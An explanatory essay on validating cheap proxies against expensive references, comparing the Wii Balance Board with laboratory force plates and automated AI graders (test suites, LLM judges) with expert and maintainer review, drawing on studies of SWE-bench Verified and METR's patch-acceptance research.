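# Validating a cheap measure against an expensive one: the Wii Balance Board and automated grading of AI

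## Two cheap measures and the expensive ones they stand in for

A proxy is a cheap measure that people use in place of an expensive one, which is called the reference measure, or gold standard. Validation means checking the proxy against the reference to find out whether it is good enough for the job. One well-documented case comes from physiotherapy, where researchers tested the Wii Balance Board, a video-game accessory, as a substitute for the force plate, a laboratory instrument. A newer case comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where developers use programs to grade the work of AI systems because human experts are slow and costly.

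### Standing balance and the force plate

When a person stands, their muscles keep correcting small leans, and each correction shifts the pressure under their feet. A force plate is a laboratory platform that measures the forces and moments (turning effects) under a standing person. A computer uses these to calculate the centre of pressure (CoP), the point on the platform where the total vertical force acts. Postural sway is the movement of the CoP while a person tries to stand still. Researchers often measure it by path length, the total distance the CoP travels during a test of perhaps half a minute. A shorter path generally means steadier standing.

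*Review of the Upright Balance Assessment Based on the Force Plate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of force plate. Uniaxial plates measure only the vertical force, while multi-axis plates also measure the horizontal forces and the moments. Either kind can provide the centre of pressure.

Sway matters outside the laboratory mainly because of falls. They kill 684,000 people a year and leave another 172 million with disabilities, according to the World Health Organization's *Step Safely*. In the United States, one in four adults aged 65 or over reports a fall each year, and these falls cause about nine million injuries, according to the CDC's *Older Adult Falls Data*. The death rate from falls in that age group rose by 21% between 2018 and 2024. Falls are much more common after a stroke. Kuipers, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) report in *Modifying center of pressure to reduce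 fall risk in adult stroke survivors* that up to 73% of survivors living in the community fall at least once in the first year after leaving hospital.

Sway gives some information about who will fall. Johansson and colleagues, whose study appears in the review *Clinical Static Balance Assessment*, measured the path length of 1,900 older people living at home and asked them about falls six and twelve months later. The people who fell had swayed more, and path length predicted falls independently of measures such as grip strength. However, the clear rise in falls appeared only among the fifth of participants with the longest paths.

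A clinician without a plate can still test balance with a stopwatch, for instance by timing how long a patient takes to stand up from a chair five times. Such tests need almost no equipment, but Ju and Park (2026) point out in *Validity of Center of Pressure Path Length* that the tests miss subtle impairments and that the examiner's skill can influence the result. Therapists also use plates for training, in which the patient watches the centre of pressure move on a screen and learns to correct it. There is therefore demand for a plate's measurements in places that don't have one.

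### The Wii Balance Board and the price gap

Nintendo designed the board for home use. Shigeru Miyamoto, a game designer at the company, recalls in Nintendo's *A New Creation* that a staff member bought two bathroom scales and found it fun to step on both at once and try to balance evenly. Ordinary scales took only four or five readings a second, and the developers interviewed in Nintendo's *The Wii Balance Board* wanted sixty for a game. After several prototypes, they put a strain gauge in each leg. This is a thin wire whose electrical resistance rises as it stretches, so it can detect a bend in the metal too slight to see. Two sensors could only tell left from right. Three would have covered every direction but left the board unstable, so the developers used four.

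The Wii Balance Board is in effect a small uniaxial force plate. It is a rigid platform, 23 by 43 centimetres, that measures the vertical force under each corner and sends the readings wirelessly to a console or, with suitable software, to a laptop. *Accuracy of force and center of pressure measures* (Bartlett, Ting and Bingham, 2014) gives its price as under 100 dollars. Nintendo had sold 42 million of them by January 2012.

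*Validity and reliability of the Nintendo Wii Balance Board* (Clark, Bryant and colleagues, 2010) was the first validation study of the board. Its abstract gives no prices, only the phrase "a fraction of the cost". Gizmodo's 2010 article on the study, *In Early Tests, $99 Wii Balance Board Outperforms $17,885 Medical Rig*, put the price ratio at about 180 to one. That figure probably came from the magazine New Scientist, which Gizmodo credited for the story. Clark's team had found the two devices comparable, so Gizmodo's headline was wrong to say the board outperformed the medical rig. Aged Care Guide's *Nintendo Wii Balance Board helps test for falls*, an Australian report on the same study, put the price of a typical plate at more than 20,000 dollars without naming the currency.

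Later sources give similar prices. *Novel 3D Force Sensors for a Cost-Effective 3D Force Plate* reports that multi-axis plates often cost upwards of 10,000 to 20,000 US dollars. Kuipers and colleagues give 100 to 200 dollars for the board and 15,000 to 50,000 for a research platform, so the platform costs 75 to 500 times as much. These comparisons slightly overstate the board's price advantage, because part of the price of a multi-axis plate pays for measuring horizontal forces and moments, which a test of quiet standing can do without, and cheaper uniaxial plates exist. Price is also not the only obstacle. Ross Clark, who led the 2010 study, described force plates to Aged Care Guide as "difficult to set up and cumbersome to transport".

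### Expert assessors and automated graders

AI developers have to measure quality too. When a system answers a multiple-choice question, a short program can compare the answer with a key. There is no key for a legal memorandum or a budget built in a spreadsheet, so somebody who knows the work has to read the result.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time expert grading takes. It presents a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built to test AI systems. OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, to write the tasks, and other experts to grade the results. Graders read the request and up to 17 reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

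For their main results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each AI model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output. That is nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At an hour per comparison, and assuming the experts judged every pair separately, grading each model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

An automated grader is any program that scores an AI system's output without a person. The simplest kind is a test suite, which runs AI-written code and counts how many checks it passes. A programmer writes the checks in advance, so this works only where someone can specify success beforehand. For the memorandum, developers instead use an LLM judge. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, and an LLM judge is one instructed to score or compare outputs. The developer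 gives it the task, one or more answers and usually a description of a good answer, and the judge returns a number or picks the best answer. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader of this general type to imitate the experts' comparisons. They describe it as faster and cheaper than the experts but don't consider it a full substitute for them.

The balance board and the automated grader save money in different ways. A force plate is expensive to buy but costs very little per test after that, so the board mostly helps people who could never have bought a plate. Expert grading costs about the same every time. An AI developer can nearly always afford some of it, and the automated grader makes many more comparisons affordable. The developer can therefore check some of the automated grades against expert ones, but a clinic that owns only a balance board cannot check even a few of its patients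 on a plate unless it can borrow one.

### Two bathroom scales

The vocabulary of validation is easiest to learn with a bathroom scale, the device Nintendo started from. Suppose a man who weighs exactly 70 kg owns two scales and steps on each five times. The first reads 72 kg every time. The second reads 67, 72, 69, 73 and 69 kg.

The first scale has a systematic bias, an error that keeps the same direction and roughly the same size from one measurement to the next. The second has random error, which varies unpredictably. Any reading is a sum:

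reading = true value + systematic bias + random error

The sum for the first scale is 70 + 2 + 0. The second scale has no bias, and its random error ranges from −3 to +3 kg.

Averaging repeated readings reduces only the second scale's error. Its five readings average exactly 70 kg. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the typical random error by the square root of *n*, so the average of 25 readings has one-fifth the typical random error of a single reading. The first scale's average will still be 2 kg too high after a thousand readings. Its owner can remove the bias only by comparing the scale with one he has reason to trust and subtracting the difference.

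Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree with each other. The first scale is perfectly reliable and the second has poor reliability. Reliability alone is not enough, since a broken scale that showed 72 kg for everybody would also be reliable. Validity is whether the readings support the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. One part of it, concurrent validity, is how closely a proxy agrees with the reference measure when both measure the same thing. Here the proxy is the bathroom scale, and the reference could be a hospital's calibrated scale.

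Patients encounter these errors. Kuipers and colleagues consulted a stroke survivor who had noticed that balance results changed from clinic to clinic, but could not tell whether this was recovery or a difference in how the clinics measured. If one clinic's equipment or procedure gives consistently higher values than another's, a patient who switches between them will seem to get better or worse even if their balance hasn't changed.

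The last term is the construct, the thing one wants to know about. If the man with the scales wants to know whether he is getting fitter, his weight is an imperfect measure even on the hospital scale, because muscle has weight too. A force plate likewise measures sway, and one must infer balance from it. Chen and colleagues warn that a very small area of sway, normally a good sign, can also come from a posture so rigid that the person copes badly with a push. For AI, the construct is the quality of the work, and the experts' preferences are evidence about it. In GDPval, those preferences often reflected style and layout as well as correctness.

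| | Standing balance | Work done by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | How well a person keeps their balance | How good the work is |
| Reference measure | Sway on a laboratory force plate | Judgement of human experts |
| Proxy | Sway on a Wii Balance Board | Score from an automated grader |
| Cost of the reference | $15,000–50,000 per research plate (Kuipers and colleagues) | Over an hour of expert time per comparison (Patwardhan and colleagues) |
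| Cost of the proxy | $100–200 per board (Kuipers and colleagues) | Computing time |

A proxy can therefore fail because it disagrees with the reference, or because the reference may itself be a poor guide to the construct. Most research on the balance board concerns its agreement with the reference. Ju and Park observe that earlier studies mainly compared the board with laboratory plates and rarely examined how it relates to established measures of fall risk.

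### Good enough for what?

Which scale is better depends on what it is used for. A man on a diet would do better with the first. If he loses 2 kg, its reading will fall from 72 to 70, because the bias is in both readings and drops out of the difference. On the second scale, the noise would hide a 2 kg loss unless he weighed himself many times. But the first scale would wrongly put a 70 kg boxer over a 71 kg limit. A ferry operator who wants the average weight of 500 passengers would also do better with the second scale, because its errors largely cancel over that many people, while the first would add a tonne to the total.

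People validate a measure for a particular use, and evidence for one use may be worth little for another. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, think the balance board may be good enough to detect differences in sway of more than 10 millimetres, but they reject it as a replacement for laboratory-grade plates. Permission to use a measure is a separate matter. *Instrumental balance assessment in Parkinson's disease and parkinsonism* rates the board's technical characteristics as adequate but rules it out for clinical assessment of patients because it is not certified as a medical device.

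Automated graders have just as many uses. A developer might want to know which of two models is better, whether this month's version improves on last month's, or which of four drafts to keep. Patwardhan and colleagues used an LLM judge for that last purpose, alongside their human grading. A grader that scores everything slightly too high doesn't change a ranking, but one that scores only one developer's models too high biases the ranking in their favor, and more grading by the same judge will not correct it.

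The same standard of proof might serve both cases, because bias and random error are calculated the same way whether the numbers come from a strain gauge or a language model, and both need a reference to be checked against. But it may not, because a metal bar bends the same way under a given load whoever is standing on it, while an LLM judge responds to the content and wording of what it grades, so its errors may shift with the task, the author or the style. What must someone show before a cheap score may replace an expensive one, and is it the same for a device as for an AI grader?

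## How the board and the grader turn a performance into a score

A score from a balance board or an automated grader depends only on a few features of the performance and the rule that combines them. So it helps to trace how a performance becomes a score before comparing a proxy with its reference.

### Four forces and one point

The strain gauge under each corner of the board produces a voltage that depends on the load, and the electronics convert the voltage into a number. Bartlett and colleagues found that every board stores factory calibration values for each sensor at loads of 0, 160 and 320 newtons (N), which software uses to convert the number into a force. For comparison, a person of about 71 kg presses down with 700 N.

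The next step is the centre of pressure. With the middle of the board as the origin, *x* running from side to side and *y* from back to front, the formulas are:

x = (L/2) × [(TR + BR) − (TL + BL)] / (TR + BR + TL + BL)

y = (W/2) × [(TR + TL) − (BR + BL)] / (TR + BR + TL + BL)

TR, BR, TL and BL are the forces at the top right, bottom right, top left and bottom left corners, where "top" means the front. L is the distance between the sensors along the long side (433 mm), and W is the distance between them along the short side (228 mm).

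Suppose the sensors register 200 N at the top right, 180 at the bottom right, 170 at the top left and 150 at the bottom left. The total is 700 N. The right side carries 60 N more than the left, and the front 40 N more than the back:

x = 216.5 × 60/700 = 18.6 mm

y = 114 × 40/700 = 6.5 mm

The person is leaning a little to the right and very slightly forward. (At least one online copy of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues has L where W belongs in the second formula, which would make *y* 12.4 mm. Leach, Mancini and colleagues (2014), in *Validating and Calibrating the Nintendo Wii Balance Board*, give the correct form.)

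The calculation turns four readings into two coordinates that don't depend on the person's weight, since doubling all four forces leaves *x* and *y* unchanged. The division also removes any error that inflates all four readings by the same percentage. An error in only one sensor does change the coordinates. If the top right sensor reads 10 N too high, *x* rises to 21.3 mm and *y* to 8.0 mm. But a constant error of this kind moves every point by nearly the same amount, so it hardly affects a measure of movement.

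To get the path length, software repeats the calculation for every set of readings and adds up the distances between successive points:

path length = sum of √[(change in x)² + (change in y)²]

Random error does more damage to the path length. A distance is never negative, so jitters to the left and right both lengthen the path instead of cancelling. Suppose electrical noise alone moves each point 0.1 mm from the last, at 40 readings a second. The board would then record a path of 120 mm in half a minute for a motionless sack of sand. This bias is systematic, so averaging over many tests will not remove it. Researchers therefore smooth the signal before they measure the path, and the amount of smoothing affects the result.

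### Missing forces, uneven timing and noise

A standing person also pushes sideways against the board, which has no sensor for this force. Because the surface is a few centimetres above the sensors, a sideways push presses harder on one side, and the calculated position moves as if the person had shifted their weight. If a 700 N person pushes sideways with 7 N on a surface 50 mm above the sensors, the calculated position moves by 7 × 50/700 = 0.5 mm. A multi-axis force plate measures the sideways force, so its software can subtract the effect. The error should be small during quiet standing, but it grows as the movement becomes more vigorous.

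To test this, Leach and colleagues put a board on top of a force plate, mounted a 58 kg pendulum on the board and let it rock back and forth like a swaying person. The board's error increased with the size of the sway, which they link to the horizontal forces. The experiment cannot establish the cause, because a pendulum's horizontal force grows with its sway, and a board whose readings were wrong by a fixed percentage would show the same pattern. They also note that the board is plastic and may bend under a heavy load.

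A separate problem is that the board does not send its readings at a steady rate. Audiffren and Contal (2016), in *Preprocessing the Nintendo Wii Board Signal*, found that the rate switched between about 35, about 54 and more than 100 readings a second within a 20-second recording. Earlier researchers had reported single rates of 30, 40 or 100. Leach and colleagues conclude that the average rate also depends on the computer that receives the signal.

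Many analysis programs treat readings as evenly spaced in time. If the centre of pressure moves 1 mm in 10 milliseconds, its speed is 100 mm per second, but a program that uses a fixed gap of 25 milliseconds will calculate 40. Analysts can convert the readings into an evenly spaced series first, and Audiffren and Contal compared several ways of doing so on simulated movements whose true speed they knew. All the methods gave reasonable positions, but the speeds differed greatly, so two laboratories using different methods could get different sway speeds from the same recording. Two common methods, repeating the last reading and drawing a straight line between neighbouring readings, did worst because they rely on one or two noisy values at a time. Averaging over a short window worked better.

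The harshest criticism of the hardware came from Pagnacco, Oggero and Wright (2011), in *Biomedical instruments versus toys*. According to Leach and colleagues' summary, the study recorded a 50 kg dead weight and a 48 kg person with a board and a force plate at the same time. The board had a resolution of only 0.5 mm, and its signal was noisy with occasional glitches. Pagnacco and colleagues blamed unshielded cables, poor electronics and slight differences in when the four sensors take their readings, which the formulas treat as simultaneous. They advised people to use the board only as a toy. One weight and one small person are little evidence for such a broad verdict, but a dead weight is a very good test of noise because its true sway is zero.

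The review *Using the Wii Fit as a tool for balance assessment and neurorehabilitation* puts the board's weight limit at about 150 kg, which excludes some patients.

### One board, several scores

Researchers usually connect the board to a laptop and calculate the centre of pressure themselves. Someone who buys the board and the game Wii Fit gets a "stillness" score instead, a percentage that the console calculates from a 30-second test.

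Negus, Cawthorne and colleagues (2019), in *Validity and reliability of the Nintendo Wii Fit Stillness score*, worked out by experiment what this percentage measures. A board can transmit to only one receiver, so they stacked two boards, connected one to a console and the other to a laptop, and had one person complete 50 trials while varying the size, direction and speed of the sway. The score closely followed the sum of the centre of pressure's side-to-side and front-to-back ranges, but it did not follow path length well. On a straight line fitted without three outliers, the score fell by about one point for each extra millimetre of combined range and reached zero at about 8.9 cm.

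If a woman stands almost still within a range of 2 cm, then wobbles once and extends the range to 5 cm, her score drops from about 69 to about 39. A man who trembles rapidly for the whole 30 seconds but stays within 2 cm still scores about 69, though his centre of pressure may have travelled much further than hers. If it did, path length would rank her as the steadier of the two.

The stillness score is nevertheless reliable. Negus and colleagues tested 24 healthy volunteers on two days and got similar scores in three of four stances. Many volunteers could not hold the fourth stance, on one leg with eyes closed, for the 30 seconds the software requires. Negus and colleagues discourage clinicians from using the score but think the same board with custom software may be useful.

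Other Wii Fit scores differ even more from established measures. *The Nintendo® Wii Fit Balance Board* reports correlations between two of the game's exercises and three scores from existing balance systems. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For "tree", a yoga pose on one leg, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.47. For "table tilt", a game in which the player leans to roll balls into holes, they were between −0.05 and 0.14, and none was statistically significant. Both exercises used the same sensors, so a good result for the board's raw signal does not validate every number that software derives from it.

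This distinction has mattered in practice. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs US college sports, recommended using Wii Fit to check athletes' balance after a possible concussion. The review *Reliability and Validity Evidence of Multiple Balance Assessments in Athletes* (2014) found no reliability or validity data to support that use. Most of the older tests it examined also lacked such data for concussion.

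### How a test suite grades code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, is an example of grading by test suite. Each problem comes from the history of a public software project, where somebody reported a fault and a programmer fixed it. An AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

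A patch that passes every test scores 1, and any other patch scores 0, even if it fails only one test out of thirty. The system's score on the benchmark is the percentage of problems it solves.

The projects' own programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject other repairs that work. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4%).

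In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail the description never mentioned. One problem is to add a feature to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is named only in the original programmer's solution. If an AI system writes a working solution but gives the function another name, the tests crash before they check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

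OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the set.

A pass on an unfair test can also be partly a measure of memory, because the projects are public and AI models learn from public code. A model that remembers the original repair can supply a name or setting that the description leaves out. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the software release that introduced the setting the tests required.

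OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space while the hidden test requires two.

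Tests can also accept code that doesn't work, because programmers can write checks only for the situations they think of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a problem from seaborn, a package for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of values failed when values were missing. The test covers only the case where both *x* and *y* values are missing, so an incorrect patch passed.

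In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on SWE-bench Verified. They generated plausible but wrong patches and used them to strengthen the tests for half of the problems. The stronger tests rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct if the new tests share the faults that OpenAI found in the old ones. But if most were wrong, the old tests had inflated some systems' scores more than others, making both the scores and the ranking unreliable.

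### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge works from a prompt, the text the developer sends to the model. For tasks with one correct result, the prompt can include a reference answer from an expert. When a task allows many good answers, developers more often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The model generates a reply, often some reasoning followed by a verdict, and a short program extracts the verdict.

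Suppose the rubric for a legal memorandum gives four points for the right filing deadline, four for the right statute and two for clear writing. A clear memo with the wrong deadline scores 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, and a clear memo that omits the statute scores 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. A client who relies on the first memo may lose the case, but adding up the points discards the difference between the two memos, just as the CoP formulas discard a person's weight.

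When the judge compares two answers instead, their order can influence the verdict, so developers often run the comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. They combine the verdicts into a win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win, so a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. The win rate doesn't show how large the differences were or whether both answers were unusable.

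Judges can also return labels. When OpenAI investigated whether models had memorised SWE-bench problems, a judge model rated each response from "none" to "strong" for how much inside knowledge it revealed. For responses rated "strong", a second judge checked that the questions had not given the answer away, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

Developers also use LLM judges to check test suites. The company Datacurve had one assess patches for 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, according to the judge's verdicts, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. The figures for Datacurve's own competing benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that result, and the comparison uses one proxy to check another, so its accuracy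 depends on the judge's.

An LLM judge can respond only to what it receives. If the developer pastes a spreadsheet into the prompt as plain text, the formulas and charts may be lost. Without a search tool, the judge cannot reliably confirm that a court case cited in a memo exists.

It is also harder to list what an AI judge fails to check. An engineer can see from the balance board's design that no sensor measures horizontal force, and a programmer can read a test suite to see what it doesn't cover. But a judge whose prompt tells it to check the arithmetic may not add up the columns. The developer has to test this, for example by putting known errors into good answers and counting how many the judge catches.

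### Work that the tests do not cover

Even a fair and thorough test suite covers only part of what makes code useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, examined the rest in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Its researchers gave an AI agent 18 tasks from two large public software projects. The projects' own programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 38% of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests.

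The researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of these by hand. The question was whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was acceptable as it stood. METR lists the faults:

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
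| Too few new tests supplied with the code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or accented letters. The agent's version passed 26 thorough tests and worked exactly like the human one. But it was longer, didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The estimated average for the four attempts that passed was 26 minutes of fixing, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole job.

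Four attempts is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR's own researchers made these judgements, although in March 2026 METR studied maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. The 38% is also out of date as a measure of AI because it comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. But the limits of the tests don't depend on the model. No test in the suite checks the documentation, so a model would get the same score whether it wrote perfect documentation or none.

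The table also shows that agreement on one part of the work is not evidence about another. The tests were a good guide to the main function, which was wrong in every attempt that failed and in only one of the four that passed. But documentation and formatting were about as bad in the attempts that passed as in those that failed. Even if the tests had matched the experts' opinion of the main function in every case, METR would have learned nothing from this about the documentation.

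The balance board also doesn't measure how hard a person pushes sideways, even if its centre-of-pressure readings agree with a force plate's to a hundredth of a millimetre. In quiet standing, sideways forces are small, so omitting them does little harm. For a test that involves hopping or stepping, a researcher would have to show separately that they don't matter, using a plate that measures them. Similarly, to assess the documentation, a developer needs a person to read it, or an LLM judge whose verdicts on documentation someone has already compared with a person's.

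## What the expensive reference can itself be checked against

Comparing a proxy with its reference shows how good the proxy is only if the reference is accurate. A laboratory can test a force plate by putting a known weight on a known spot and checking whether the plate's readings match both. Nobody can test a lawyer's opinion of a memorandum this directly, so developers have to use weaker methods to find out how often their experts are wrong.

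### Known weights

Bartlett and colleagues tested nine balance boards with known weights. Three boards were little used, and students had used the other six in a teaching laboratory for four years. To test position, they fixed weights to a steel pole with a domed nut at its tip, so that the whole load pressed on one point. They stood the pole on five marked points of each board, twice with 14.3 kg and twice with 45.8 kg, and compared the calculated centre of pressure with the marked point. To test force, they turned the board upside down and loaded each foot separately.

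They combined the errors into a total uncertainty, a range around a reading that probably contains the true value. One part is instrument error, which covers how far the sensors depart from a straight line and from their own earlier readings. The others are the fluctuation within a single recording and the scatter of the errors across loads and positions. If the parts are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. For side-to-side position:

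√(2.1² + 2.6² + 2.3²) = 4.1 mm

The total uncertainty was 3.5 mm from front to back and 9.1 N for force, a little less than the weight of a litre of water. Four years of student use made no significant difference. Repeated readings on one board agreed more closely, to within about 1.5 mm and 4.5 N, so Bartlett and colleagues consider the board best for comparing readings from the same device.

A guideline for posturography, the measurement of sway, recommends an uncertainty of 0.1 mm, about a fortieth of the board's. The force plate in the same study would also fail this standard, because its manufacturer gives an uncertainty of 1.5 mm. Huurnink, Fransz and colleagues (2014), in *On "Comparison of a laboratory grade force platform with a Nintendo Wii Balance Board"*, object that the guideline doesn't justify its limits and that the older papers it cites require only errors below 1 mm. The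 position of a single point is also a harsh test for a device that people use to measure movement, because a constant shift in position hardly changes the path length.

Bartlett and colleagues then put the pole and weights on the force plate. The plate's total uncertainty was 3.5 mm along one axis and 4.7 mm along the other, two to three times the figure on its data sheet and about as bad as the board's. They suspect the procedure inflated the result, because a person cannot put a pole down on exactly the same spot every time and the calculation counts each miss as instrument error.

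The researchers had determined the masses of the weights using two force plates, which agreed to within 0.8 N, so they could not use the same weights to test how accurately a plate measures force. A laboratory can avoid this circularity by buying weights that the supplier has compared with a national standard of mass.

Unlike a dead weight, a person also pushes sideways on the plate. Huurnink and colleagues cite a test by Faber and colleagues in which a portable plate designed for balance measurements had a typical position error of 1.4 to 1.8 mm when the forces came from different directions. So a plate's error under a dead weight may understate its error during a balance test, but a laboratory can measure that error too by applying known sideways forces.

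### How the reference's error enters the comparison

When researchers compare a board with a plate while a person stands on them, they see only the difference between two readings, and each reading has its own error. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, or typical size. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the differences = variance of the board's errors + variance of the plate's errors

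If the typical error is 3 mm for the board and 4 mm for a poor force plate, the typical difference between them is √(9 + 16) = 5 mm. With a better plate, whose typical error is 1 mm, the difference falls to √(9 + 1) = 3.2 mm. The board then looks much more accurate, although its own error is still 3 mm. Huurnink and colleagues used this argument in an exchange with Pagnacco's group, who had criticised the force plate used in the Huurnink study.

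Anyone who knows the plate's error can also calculate the board's error from the differences between their readings. In the first case, subtracting the plate's variance from that of the differences gives 25 − 16 = 9, so the board's typical error is 3 mm. But this works only if the plate's error was the same in both tests. Bartlett's test of the plate found an uncertainty of 4.7 mm along the worse axis, while the data sheet gives 1.5 mm. If careless placement of the pole explains the excess, it contributed √(4.7² − 1.5²) = 4.5 mm. Yet the boards' total uncertainty was no more than 4.1 mm along either axis, which is less than placement alone should have caused. Either the researchers placed the pole more precisely on the boards, or that plate was less accurate than its data sheet states.

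The two instruments' errors must also be independent. If both err in the same direction on the same trials, part of the error cancels out of the difference and the proxy looks more accurate than it is. This is a serious concern with AI graders. If an expert and an LLM judge both give too much credit to a confident, well-formatted answer, part of their agreement comes from that shared bias.

Verdicts of "right" or "wrong" behave similarly. If an expert and a grader are each correct on 90% of items and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If the expert were never wrong, the same grader would agree with the expert on 90%. A developer therefore needs to know the expert's error rate to calculate the grader's accuracy from their agreement.

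### Checkable answers and planted errors

Sometimes a developer can check an expert's verdict against a measurement. If a programmer accepts a change that is supposed to make software faster, anyone can time the software before and after. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 such changes, all written by AI agents and accepted by the projects' maintainers. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower in the main test. Nearly half of the 30 changed how the software handled inputs that the accompanying tests never reached. The sample is small, and a change that brings no gain in one test may help in another. Still, these approvals were poor evidence that the changes worked as described.

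An answer key can be wrong too. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The research organisation Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10% of these were flawed, but OpenAI's later audit put the share at 16% or more. Experts had approved the tests that served as the answer key, so those tests were not an independent check on expert judgement.

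An evaluator can test both experts and LLM judges by planting errors in sound work. An expert who finds 18 of 20 planted errors misses about 10% of errors of that kind. The evaluator must also leave some pieces unchanged, because an expert who objects to everything would find all 20. This test gives a real error rate, but only for the kinds of mistakes the evaluator thought to plant. It cannot test an expert's opinion on whether a legal memorandum is persuasive.

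Tests can be checked in the same way. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a review system in which an AI model writes a new test for each patch. The system first runs the test on the old code, which is known to be faulty, and uses the test only if it fails there. In one example, a web framework gave uploaded files inconsistent access permissions. The new test failed on the old code, which set the permission to 600 instead of 644, and passed on the patched code. The system correctly accepted the patch without asking a model to judge it.

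Many tests in real projects would fail this check. In most of the fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, the accompanying tests also pass on the unfixed code, so passing them is no evidence that the fix works. Such tests are understandable, because programmers usually write tests to check what software does, not how fast it runs.

### Human patches that maintainers had already merged

In a study METR published in March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush tested their experts on work that projects had already accepted. They mainly wanted to find out how many AI-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers of widely used Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The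 maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. If their standards had matched the original decisions exactly, they would have accepted all 47, but they accepted 32 (68%).

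Across the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing their acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The tests needed no adjustment because every human patch passes them. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

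The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad one. Among the AI patches that passed the tests, they accepted about 40%. If *g* is the share of these patches that are good and *f* is the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one, then:

0.40 = 0.68 × g + f × (1 − g)

If maintainers never accept a bad patch (*f* = 0), about 58% of the patches were good. If they accept one bad patch in five (*f* = 0.2), about 41% were. To estimate *f*, METR would have needed patches known to be bad as well as ones known to be good, just as a laboratory tests a scale with both light and heavy weights.

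The 68% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points. METR states that its error margins don't include this uncertainty. A merge is also itself a human decision, as *Merged, Not Measured* shows, so METR was in much the same position as Bartlett and colleagues, who had measured their weights on force plates.

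The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other code, or failing to solve the problem at all. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality with Claude 4 Opus. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker there than the Anthropic models.

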